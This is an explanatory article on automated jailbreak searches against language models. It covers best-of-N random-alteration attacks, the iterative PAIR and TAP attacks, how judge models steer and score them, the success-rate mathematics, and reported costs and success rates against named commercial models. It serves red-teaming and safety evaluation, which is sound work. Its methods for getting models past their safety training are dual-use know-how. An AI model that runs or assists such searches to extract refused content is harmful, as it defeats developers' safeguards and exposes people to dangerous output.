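# Automated judges and best-of-N search in jailbreaking language models

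## What is an automated jailbreak search, and why does it need a judge?

An automated jailbreak search is a procedure for getting a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. It sends the model many versions of a forbidden request and uses a second program, the judge, to detect harmful answers. Researchers and AI companies run these searches to find weaknesses before other people do and to measure how well a model's safeguards hold up. Someone who wants the harmful answer can run the same search.

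### What safety training withholds

Some of the text a language model learns from concerns malware, fraud and weapons. Developers can filter out part of it, but the datasets are too large to be sure of catching everything, and some dangerous knowledge is also useful. For example, a model that writes good code can write code for an intruder. So developers then train the model to refuse harmful requests. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, call the technique well established but note that human ratings can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. The trained model has a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests, but it mostly retains the knowledge it would need to answer them.

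A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content that its safety training is meant to prevent. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly defines it as an attack by the model's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Some jailbreaks exploit conflicts between the model's tendency to follow instructions and its safety training. Others put the request in a form that the model can interpret but its safety training didn't cover.

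### Why a model can refuse once and answer later

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero the software always takes the most likely token, and at higher values it picks unlikely tokens more often. Commercial chat services normally leave some randomness in. Because each token affects the ones after it, a single unlikely token near the start can change the rest of the response, so a model that nearly always refuses a request can occasionally answer it.

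Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying only the temperature and the random seed. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the requests. Randomness drove much of this. For Llama 3.1 8B, 5.1% of requests changed label between seeds at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature one. In a closer look at the same model, labels changed most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm, so a good part of the instability occurs where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear.

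This finding is compatible with an older result that seems to contradict it. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of refusals, ran the same test three times on 26 open models and found that random sampling barely changed their overall refusal rates. The average can stay the same if a few requests flip from refusal to answer and a few others flip the other way. The average that a benchmark reports therefore doesn't show whether an attacker can succeed, since an attacker needs the model to answer only one particular request once.

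Repeating a request many times makes at least one harmful answer more likely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five small open models, without changing the requests' wording. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single answer using its most likely wording, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge identified the harmful answers, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the increase is hard to dispute.

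### The three parts of a search

That experiment contains all the parts of a search in simple form. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case as a pipeline of an attacker, a target and a judge, and NIST lists the same three components in its account of automated testing.

The attacker is whatever produces the attempts. It can be as simple as a loop that resends the same request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, it is a small program that randomly alters the text of the request each time. In an iterative attack such as PAIR, it is another language model, which writes each new attempt based on earlier answers.

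The target model receives the attempt and returns an answer. The search only needs to send text and read the reply, as an ordinary user can, without access to the model's inner workings.

The judge then receives the answer and the original request, not the altered version, and decides whether the answer fulfils the request. Its verdict may be a yes or no, or a score that is converted to a yes or no using a threshold. The attacker keeps producing attempts until the verdict is yes or the budget of N attempts runs out.

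### What repetition buys

Suppose that a single attempt at a given request succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All N fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. Everything else is at least one success:

$$P(\text{at least one success in } N \text{ attempts}) = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

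If a model refuses 99 attempts in 100, then p = 1%, and ten attempts have a 9.6% chance of at least one success. With a hundred attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and with five hundred it is more than 99%. The chance is about 63% whenever p is small and the number of attempts is about 1/p, so an attempt that works once in ten thousand tries also has a 63% chance of working at least once in ten thousand tries.

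Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the same formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, but warn that it describes one request with a fixed p. It may not describe an attack that learns from earlier answers, because p changes as the search goes on, or a whole set of requests, because some are far easier to get answered than others.

For a whole set of requests, researchers report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests for which the attack succeeds. ASR@N is the share for which at least one of N attempts succeeds, so ASR@1 is the rate when each request gets one attempt. Because ASR@N counts requests rather than answers, it can be much higher than the share of answers that are harmful. If an attack makes 1,000 attempts at each of 100 requests, and 60 of the requests yield exactly one harmful answer each, ASR@1000 is 60% although only 0.06% of the answers are harmful.

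The requests used in this field very often come from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). It contains 510 harmful tasks, 400 in text alone and 110 with an image, on subjects from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and copyright. It also provides a classifier to judge the answers. An answer counts as a success if the model clearly tried to do the task, even if, for example, the code it wrote would not run. For efficiency, HarmBench's own procedure takes only the target model's most likely answer to each attempt, which also removes the randomness described above.

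### Why repetition needs a judge

The formula gives the chance that at least one of the N answers is harmful, but someone still has to find that answer. A person who collects ten thousand answers and picks one at random succeeds with probability p, the same as if they had asked once. Repetition helps only if they can tell which answer to pick.

The same problem occurs outside jailbreaking. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had a small model attempt mathematics problems repeatedly. At least one attempt was correct for 82.9% of the problems with 100 tries each, and for 98.44% with 10,000. But two common ways of choosing a final answer, a majority vote and a model that scores solutions, barely benefited from the extra tries. The largest improvement over that range was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly, because the methods often failed to select a correct solution when one was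 available.

A person can do the selecting when there are only a few answers. At a minute each, ten answers take ten minutes, but ten thousand answers to a single request take about a month of full-time work. Angell and colleagues generated 3.13 million answers from each model. At the same pace, a reader working 2,000 hours a year would need 26 years to read one model's answers. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, gives this as the reason the field has come to depend on automated judges. People still read some answers, but only in the hundreds. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry benchmark, calibrates its judge on 859 answers with human labels. Nine reviewers each read the first 40, and a single reviewer read the rest.

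Refusals tend to sound alike, so early studies counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. This check can greatly overstate how often an attack works. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to the 2023 model Llama 2-7B, 100 times each. By the refusal-phrase check, the attack succeeded on 100% of the requests. The figure fell to 50% when a language model judged the answers using a written scoring guide, which covers whether an answer is specific and convincing as well as whether it refuses. One author's informal reading gave about 42%. Some answers contained no refusal but were useless because they were incoherent text scattered with words from the request.

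Better judges still disagree about borderline answers, and repeating a request produces many of them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated harmless requests that models had refused, four more times each. Most refusals held, but a meaningful share did not. The share that did not hold depended heavily on the rule for handling disagreements between two judges. For one model, it ranged from 1.1% to 29.1% under different defensible rules.

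### The judge's two jobs

A judge can work during the attack or after it. During the attack, a search judge ends the search by flagging an answer as harmful, or steers it by giving scores that show the attacker which attempts came closest. After the attack, a scoring judge, which can be a person, decides what counts as a success in the published ASR. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the first study of that method, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used a language model to stop each search and then read every flagged answer themselves.

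Often, though, the same model both guides the search and scores the final results. A search keeps going until its judge accepts an answer, which may be harmful or may be one that the judge gets wrong. If the same judge then scores that answer again, it will tend to repeat the mistake. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2024 that several earlier papers had scored their attacks with the metric that the attack was optimising, and warned that this can lead to "substantial gaming". Nguyen and colleagues advise keeping the final judge separate where possible, but disclose that the model behind their own final scores had helped to guide two of the eight attacks they compared.

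### Counting a judge's errors

A judge can produce false positives, which are harmless or useless answers that it calls successes, and false negatives, which are harmful answers that it misses. To estimate how often each error occurs, someone has to label a sample of answers by hand and compare those labels with the judge's verdicts. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, did this for 600 answers. Their automated judge, which consisted of three scoring checks that all had to agree, wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. The invented counts below apply roughly those error rates to 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful.

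| | Judge flags it | Judge does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 76 (true positives) | 24 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless or useless answer | 21 (false positives) | 879 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 97 | 903 | 1,000 |

Three measures come out of this table:

- **Recall** is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags: 76 of 100, or 76%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless or useless answers that it flags: 21 of 900, or 2.3%.
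- **Precision** is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful: 76 of 97, or 78%.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure here. This judge scores 95.5%, but a judge that never flagged anything would score 90% and be useless. The human labels are also uncertain. Timm and colleagues had two people independently label a fifth of their sample, and the two agreed well but not perfectly (0.80 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

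The two kinds of error also have different effects. When a search judge misses a harmful answer, the search discards a success and keeps trying. When it flags a useless one, the search stops too early. If people then check the flagged answer, the request is recorded as a failure, although further attempts might have succeeded. If nobody checks, it is recorded as a success and the published ASR is too high. Precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful, depends on how rare harmful answers are as well as on the judge, so a figure measured on a balanced sample can be much too high for a search in which nearly every answer is a refusal.

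## How does best-of-N jailbreaking work, and what did its first tests find?

Best-of-N jailbreaking sends a model many randomly garbled copies of one forbidden request until a judge flags an answer. Hughes and colleagues introduced the method in December 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They found it while testing models that take spoken input. Changing one feature of a recording at a time had little effect, but repeatedly trying random combinations of changes worked. This approach also worked on text and images.

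### The loop

In each attempt, a program randomly alters the original request. For text, it changes individual letters. For a model that reads images, it puts the request in a picture as text and varies the lettering and background. For a model that takes audio, it varies features of the recording such as speed, pitch and background noise. The target model answers and the judge grades the answer. If the judge decides the attempt failed, the program makes a new random alteration of the original request, for up to N attempts.

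The alterations have to leave the request legible, since a model can't fulfil a request it can't make out. Hughes and colleagues chose text changes that left requests readable to people even when all the changes were applied at once, and did little tuning beyond that.

The search uses each verdict only to determine whether to stop, so earlier failures don't improve later attempts. This wastes information, but it allows attempts to run in parallel. It also means that, for each request, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a freshly altered copy succeeds. The person running the search needs no skill in writing jailbreaks.

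### The 2024 results

Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, leaving out its copyright tasks and those that come with background material. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request in text and 7,200 in images and audio, and normally set the target model's temperature to 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers, even when it was also the target, and the researchers filtered and then read the answers it flagged. They counted an answer as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even incomplete information. The rates below therefore include answers that fall short of complete, working instructions, although the researchers describe most of the successes as comprehensive.

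The researchers ran the full search only once per model. They estimated success rates for smaller budgets by repeatedly reshuffling the recorded attempts, so the middle columns of this table are averages over simulated searches. The costs cover both the target model and the judge.

| Target model (text) | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 | Listed cost, N = 100 | Listed cost, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
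| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | $3 | $321 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $13 | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $9 | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $14 | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | $22 | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $34 | $3,428 |

When the researchers sent each of 159 requests once, in plain wording, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one of them (0.6%). With 10,000 altered copies of each request, the number rose to about 124 requests (78%). For Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from none to half. The researchers had switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same.

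On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the requests that the full search got answered needed no more than 100 attempts. On the two Gemini models, only 22% to 30% did, so a test with few attempts would have made Gemini look far safer relative to the others than a long test does. The success rate kept rising, roughly as a power law, across the whole range of attempts that the researchers tested.

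Images were usually harder to exploit than text. After 7,200 attempts, success rates for images ranged from 25% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 88% on Claude 3 Opus. On GPT-4o, the rate was 56% for images and 87% for text with the same number of attempts. The success rate for audio was 59% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 10 points higher than for text, and roughly 71% on the version of GPT-4o that holds spoken conversations. A model can thus be fairly resistant in one medium and much weaker in another, and the ranking of media differs between models.

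The search can also be combined with other attacks. The researchers put a fixed opening passage, designed to weaken refusals in general, before every request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By itself, the passage got the model to answer 6.3% of the requests. When the researchers randomly altered the passage and request together, the search needed fewer than 300 attempts to reach the success rate that had taken 6,000 without the passage. A jailbreak that rarely works in a single attempt can therefore still matter, because anything that raises the chance of success per attempt reduces the number of attempts needed.

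### What a search costs

Hughes and colleagues estimated that attacking GPT-4o with up to 100 attempts per request cost about $9 and succeeded on about 50% of requests. Allowing 10,000 attempts cost $866 and raised the success rate by 39 percentage points. The search stops working on a request once an attempt succeeds, so the hardest requests cost the most. That is presumably also why Gemini 1.5 Flash cost more than twice as much to attack as GPT-4o, even though it is cheap to query.

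The $9 figure for a budget of 100 attempts is probably too low, because the listed costs rise in proportion to the budget. A search that stops at its first success makes more attempts per round early on, since most requests are still running during the first hundred rounds and only the hardest ones remain at the end. Going by GPT-4o's success rates, the first hundred rounds contain about 3% of all the attempts in the full run. If the full run really cost $866, a budget of 100 would cost closer to $30, which almost anyone could still afford.

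For cheap targets such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the judge accounted for 95% of the cost. The full run on GPT-4o-mini cost $321, of which about $16 went to the model under attack. The researchers note that a cheaper judge would reduce the total considerably. It would need to be about as accurate for the saving to be real.

### Altered requests against plain repetition

A language model's answers vary even when the input doesn't, so Hughes and colleagues tested whether altering requests helps by also sending the same requests 500 times unaltered. With text at temperature 1, the success rate for altered requests was 3.5 times that for unaltered ones on two of the three models they highlight, and 22 times on the third. (Their text attributes the 22-fold gain to GPT-4o, but it probably belongs to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the success rates given alongside it fit their cost table only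 if the two models are swapped.) With images, 500 unaltered repetitions got nothing harmful from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

At temperature 0, plain repetition achieved almost nothing on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is expected, because the same input should give the same answer, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. Altered requests still worked. Compared with temperature 1, their success rate after 10,000 attempts fell by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop. The alterations can therefore supply most of the variation the search needs without random sampling.

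Best-of-N search requires the input or the sampling to vary between attempts. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one attack in their first experiments used a fixed input on a model at temperature 0, so its hundred attempts were in effect one attempt repeated. The fault was hard to see by reading the stored answers because every one was genuine. The researchers now count how many different answers each request produces.

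Their corrected experiment separates the two sources of variation more cleanly than the 2024 study. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 requests from HarmBench, with 100 attempts each, at temperature 1. Plain repetition got 52 of the requests answered, paraphrases got 69, and random changes to the letters got 89. Hughes and colleagues attribute their results to added variation in general, not to particular alterations. The gap between 69 and 89 complicates that account. Paraphrases and random letter changes both give the model a new input every time, so the gap suggests that, at least for this model, some kinds of variation affect its behaviour more than others.

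The gain from resending the same request also depends on the model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tests combinations of attacks and defences. In one comparison, repeated tries raised the success rate of unaltered requests from 7% to 22% on Llama 3, but only from about 5% to 7% on GPT-4o and from about 3% to 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. For models like the last two, a test that only resends the request would miss most of the jailbreaks that a search with altered inputs can find.

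*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) examined attacks that try to improve the wording of a request step by step. For most of them, later versions of the request worked no better than the first, so much of their success may have come from drawing more answers rather than from better wording.

### Sending a successful input again

Hughes and colleagues took inputs that had worked once in a best-of-N search and sent each another 100 times, unchanged, at temperature 1. On average, these inputs produced a harmful answer about 30% of the time in text, 25% in images and 15% in audio. The text rate was 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% for GPT-4o and 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

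To see what these numbers imply, let q be the chance that one particular altered input gets a harmful answer. This chance can differ from one altered copy of a request to the next. A search is more likely to stop on inputs with a high q, so the expected success rate on resending is not the average of q but

$$\text{resending rate} = \frac{E[q^2]}{E[q]}$$

where E stands for the average over all the altered copies that the program might produce. If every copy had the same chance, the resending rate would simply equal the success rate of an ordinary attempt. If the search worked by stumbling on copies that always succeed, the resending rate would be 100%.

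The measured rates are far from both extremes. The researchers conclude that the method exploits randomness in the system and doesn't discover reliable weak spots. The low rates support the second claim, since an input that fails two times out of three isn't a reliable way to jailbreak the model. The search found such an input partly because it was better than most and partly because the model happened to comply that time.

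But 30% is also far higher than the success rate of an ordinary attempt. For a request that takes a thousand attempts, the average chance per attempt is around 0.1%. An input that works 30% of the time is hundreds of times more likely to succeed than a typical altered copy, so the alterations must do more than give the model another chance to produce a different random response. They change the chance of success itself. Most lower it or leave it the same, but occasionally they raise it a lot.

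The results at temperature 0 are consistent with this. A resent input tended to succeed either nearly always or nearly never, because with little randomness in the sampling, the outcome depends mostly on the input. Yet the researchers found no meaningful pattern in which alterations worked for which requests. When they showed models lists of successful and unsuccessful inputs, the models didn't identify a difference either. Blocking the inputs that have worked so far would do little to stop the attack, since the next search makes new ones at random, and defenders have no known feature of successful inputs to filter for.

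Some failed repeats may be due to an inconsistent judge rather than the target model. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if ten repeated verdicts agreed, and the measured success rate of best-of-N on Llama-3.1-70B fell by 24 points. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, the repeated verdicts always agreed and the drop disappeared. Their test sets were small, some with only ten requests, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

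### New inputs or new answers

Someone with 1,000 attempts to spend could send 1,000 different altered inputs once each, or 100 inputs ten times each. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, treats these as two separate budgets: N altered inputs, and M answers to each. For a single request, the chance of at least one success is

$$P(N, M) = 1 - \left(E\left[(1-q)^M\right]\right)^N$$

The inner part is the chance that one altered input fails M times in a row, averaged over the possible alterations. Raising it to the power N gives the chance that all N inputs fail.

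When q is small for every input, M answers to one input are about M times as likely to succeed as one answer, so only the product N × M matters. This stops being true once M is large enough for the inputs with higher q to have succeeded already, because further answers to them are wasted and further answers to the others are unlikely to succeed.

Suppose one altered copy in 100 has a 30% chance of success each time it is sent, and the others have none. Sending 1,000 copies once each then succeeds with probability 95%. Sending 500 copies twice each lowers this only slightly, to 92%. With 100 copies sent ten times each, the probability drops to 62%, and with ten copies sent 100 times each it is about 10%, because usually none of the ten copies can succeed.

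Biroli tested the idea on five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, with up to 400 harmful requests, 100 altered inputs per request and 300 answers per input. Most experiments altered the input by adding noise to the numbers that represent it inside the model, and a further test with changed letters showed the same structure. Biroli's mathematical model assigns each request a ceiling, which is its chance of success under the most favourable alteration. Each alteration falls short of that ceiling by a random amount. The model uses five numbers to describe how ceilings and shortfalls vary across all the requests, and it reproduced the measured success rates on the two-budget grid with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. Fitting every request separately, with 800 numbers, only reduced the error to 3.4 points.

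According to the theory, extra answers to the same input begin to lose value when their number approaches one divided by the typical ceiling. Below that point, the better choice between a new input and another answer is whichever takes less compute. Changing letters at random takes almost no compute, so there is no reason to request more than one answer per input when using this method, and Hughes and colleagues' loop is close to the best division of attempts. Extra answers are worthwhile when a new input takes more compute than another answer, for example when a second language model has to write each input.

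In the theory, temperature changes only how heavily an alteration's shortfall counts and leaves the ceiling unchanged. Using only data from temperature 1, Biroli predicted success rates at four other temperatures with errors 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than under the assumption that temperature also changes the ceiling. This would help explain why Hughes and colleagues' success rates fell so little when they lowered the temperature, although a temperature of exactly 0 is a special case in which the model hardly samples at all.

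Biroli also looked inside the models for differences between inputs that weren't visible in the text. A linear formula, applied to a model's internal state after it had read an altered input but before it answered, explained 69% of the variation in how often that input succeeded. So the pattern that Hughes and colleagues failed to find in the wording may exist in the model's internal reaction to it, which a developer can measure but an outside attacker can't. The absolute success rates in these experiments deserve little weight, because one of Biroli's two judges flagged 4.4% of the answers and the other flagged 0.3%. The relation between the two budgets is more reliable than those rates, but nobody has yet tested it on large commercial models.

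### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 date from 2024 and are at least two generations old. The attack's success rates against them show how well it worked on the leading models of that year and shouldn't be read as estimates for current ones.

There is less evidence on newer models. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the text method in 2026 with 100 attempts per request and reached 89% on Llama-3.1-8B, 92% on Qwen2.5-7B and 62% on Gemma-2-9B, but these are small open models from 2024. Hughes and colleagues report in the 2025 version of their paper that the method also works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Feng and colleagues repeated the text search on 159 HarmBench requests with GPT-4.1-mini, a model from April 2025. After 1,000 attempts, the success rate was 93% according to one automated judge and 89% according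 to another. GPT-4o-mini had reached 85% with the same number of attempts in 2024. People had checked the 2024 successes, so the higher rates don't establish that the newer model was weaker, but they give no sign that a year of development had made it harder to jailbreak.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, used best-of-N on commercial services in August and September 2025 to try to get models to continue copyrighted books word for word, a kind of request that the 2024 study had left out. For the first Harry Potter novel, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied after 258 attempts and GPT-4.1 after 5,179, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 needed no jailbreak. The search stopped when an answer contained a long enough exact match with the book's next lines, so the result doesn't depend on a language model to judge harm. After that first success, Claude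 reproduced nearly the whole book, but GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter.

None of these studies runs a long random search against a frontier model from 2026. The nearest evidence is in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which put 7,826 harmful requests into six fixed disguises and sent each version once. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it. Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers in 80 of 46,956 attempts (0.17%), and Claude Fable 5 in 17 (0.04%).

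Those low rates are for single attempts. If random alterations worked as often as these disguises, and each attempt were independent, 1,000 attempts per request would get at most 82% of the requests answered on Opus 4.8 and 30% on Fable 5. The true figures would be lower, perhaps much lower, because the calculation assumes that every request is equally easy. If the few successes all come from a handful of easy requests, the others could remain unanswered after any number of attempts. Trying each request only once can't show whether the successes are concentrated in this way.

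## How does a judge's score steer an iterative attack such as PAIR?

Best-of-N search doesn't use failed attempts, but in an iterative attack a second language model, the attacker model, receives them before it writes the next attempt. The judge's score for a failed attempt can therefore affect what the search tries next, as well as whether it stops.

### The loop

The best-known iterative attack is PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. It repeats four steps:

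1. The attacker model writes an attempt in ordinary language.
2. The target model answers. It sees only this attempt and none of the earlier ones.
3. The judge scores the answer.
4. If the score counts as a success, the search stops. If not, the attempt, the answer and the score go back to the attacker model, which notes what to change and writes a new attempt.

PAIR runs many of these conversations, called streams, in parallel. Chao and colleagues normally used 30 streams of up to three attempts each, so a request got at most 90 attempts.

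*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) added branching. In its method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), the attacker model writes four variations of each attempt instead of one, and each variation can lead to four more. To keep the tree from growing too large, TAP prunes it twice per round. Before anything goes to the target, a judge model removes variations that no longer match the original request. After the target answers, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search. Otherwise, TAP keeps only the ten highest-scoring attempts for the next round.

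### Why the attempts are not independent

For a search on a single request, let pₙ be the chance that attempt n succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is then

$$P = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_N)$$

In best-of-N jailbreaking, every attempt at a given request has the same chance of success, p, so the expression reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^N. In PAIR, each attempt in a stream depends on the earlier ones. Its chance of success can rise as the attacker model adapts to the answers, or fall as the model stops producing new approaches.

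Ten attempts with a constant 5% chance of success succeed at least once with probability 40%. If the chance starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with each attempt, the probability is 97%. If it starts at 5% and halves each time, the probability is 10%, and further attempts add almost nothing. The success rate of the first attempt therefore doesn't determine the success rate of a longer search.

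PAIR's streams run separately, so if each succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of thirty succeeds is about 1 − (1 − s)³⁰. This is approximate because the streams get different starting instructions and may not all have the same chance of success. The formula doesn't apply to branches within a TAP search, because they share ancestors and compete for the same ten places.

Dependence between attempts also affects how researchers can measure these attacks. Hughes and colleagues reshuffled attempts to estimate success at smaller budgets, but this would make no sense within a PAIR stream, because the attacker model wrote the third attempt in reply to the second. There is also no reason to expect the rough power law that they found for best-of-N. The usual explanation for it assumes that each request has a fixed chance of success per attempt, which isn't true in an iterative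 attack.

Chao and colleagues found that a PAIR stream was most likely to succeed on its first or second attempt, and that further attempts brought diminishing returns. Beyond 50 attempts, performance dropped because the attacker model got stuck in a loop. The first attempt in a stream comes before any feedback, so a good part of PAIR's success must come from starting thirty separate streams. TAP also depends on breadth. Without branching, its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%, even though the search made more attempts on average.

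### Results in 2023 and 2024

In their own tests on 100 requests, Chao and colleagues reported success rates for PAIR of 88% on the open model Vicuna, 73% on Gemini Pro and 48% on a version of GPT-4. Successful searches on these three models took 10 to 24 attempts on average. GCG, the leading automated attack at the time, used about 256,000 queries per request and needed access to the model's internals. PAIR did poorly on the models with the strongest safety training, succeeding on 4% of requests with Llama 2 and at most 3% with two early Claude models.

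Mehrotra and colleagues compared PAIR with TAP on 50 requests, using GPT-4 as the judge during the search. They scored the results both with GPT-4 and by reading the answers themselves, without knowing which attack had produced each one.

| Target model | PAIR, GPT-4 judge | PAIR, people | PAIR, mean attempts | TAP, GPT-4 judge | TAP, people | TAP, mean attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 4% | 66.4 |
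| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 68% | 37.7 | 76% | 80% | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 74% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 58% | 47.1 | 84% | 76% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 62% | 40.3 | 94% | 88% | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 62% | 11.3 | 96% | 76% | 12.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 22% | 55.0 | 60% | 42% | 116.2 |

TAP beat PAIR on every model in the table whether GPT-4 or people judged the answers, but the size of its lead depended on the judge. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP led by 40 points when GPT-4 judged and by 18 when people did. On GPT-4o, it led by 16 points when GPT-4 judged and by 26 when people did. Human ratings were mostly lower than GPT-4's, but they were higher for PAIR on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, presumably because only a score of 10 from GPT-4 counted as a success and people accepted some answers that it had scored lower.

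### What has replaced them

PAIR and TAP now serve mainly as baselines. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave each of eleven attacks up to 100 attempts per request and averaged their success rates over five models. PAIR reached 60.8%, TAP 70.3% and Best-of-N 81.3%. ReNeLLM, which has a language model rewrite and disguise each request, reached 98.7% and needed about four attempts on average. All of these figures come from an automated judge, Llama Guard 4.

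The averages don't show how sharply the ranking changes with the target model. On GPT-4o, TAP (85.0%) and PAIR (78.5%) did far better than best-of-N (54.5%). On OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, best-of-N reached 92.0% and 71.0%, compared with 58.0% and 22.5% for TAP. The ranking also depends on the number of attempts. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% after five attempts, but best-of-N had overtaken it by the hundredth. An attacker model can write a plausible input straight away, while random alterations take more attempts to produce one that happens to work.

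That early advantage also appears on more recent models. With 20 attempts per request, TAP succeeded on 50% of requests on GPT-5, 43% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 7%, 12% and 2% for best-of-N. He and colleagues also built a new attack, ReCode, which reached 85%, 46% and 80% on these models. ReCode rewrites the request in a single pass for each attempt instead of refining the wording step by step, so better use of feedback is unlikely to explain its lead over TAP.

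Other successors make more use of feedback than PAIR did. In *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026), the attacker model holds a long conversation with the target, and a judge rates every reply as no violation, a violation or a severe one. The attacker model uses that rating when planning its next message. If a conversation fails, the search can return to a promising earlier point. It also stores successful tactics for later requests. The same judge steers the conversation and decides whether the attack has succeeded.

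### Graded scores and yes-or-no verdicts

A judge for best-of-N only has to recognise success, but in an iterative attack every answer before the last is a failure, so the score can guide the search only if it ranks failures. A judge that identifies every harmful answer correctly and gives everything else a 1 would be perfect for best-of-N. It would be little help in an iterative attack, because a partial answer would get the same score as a flat refusal even if it was closer to success.

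This argument is sound, but it matters less for PAIR and TAP than one might expect. Early work with PAIR used GPT-4 as a judge with a 10-point scale. In the main experiments of the 2024 revision, Chao and colleagues used a judge that only labels answers safe or unsafe. Every failure then had the same score, but the attack still worked. The score adds little because the attacker model also receives the target's answer, which can show whether the target refused outright, misunderstood or partly complied.

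Mehrotra and colleagues tested this by replacing TAP's 10-point scale with a yes or no. Success on GPT-4 Turbo went from 84% to 86%, a difference of one request in 50. With a yes-or-no score, all failures tie, and TAP chooses among them arbitrarily. Ranking may have made so little difference because most searches ended before it could. It can't affect anything before the third round, the first two rounds contain at most 20 attempts, and the average search took about 22. A harder target that forced longer searches might give a different result.

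The judge's power to end the search mattered far more. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as TAP's judge, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%. The weaker judge kept mistaking failures for successes, so the average search stopped after 4.4 attempts. GPT-4 scored the results in both cases, which favours the searches it had guided. But this bias can't explain much of the 80-point gap, because people rated 76% of the GPT-4-guided searches as successful.

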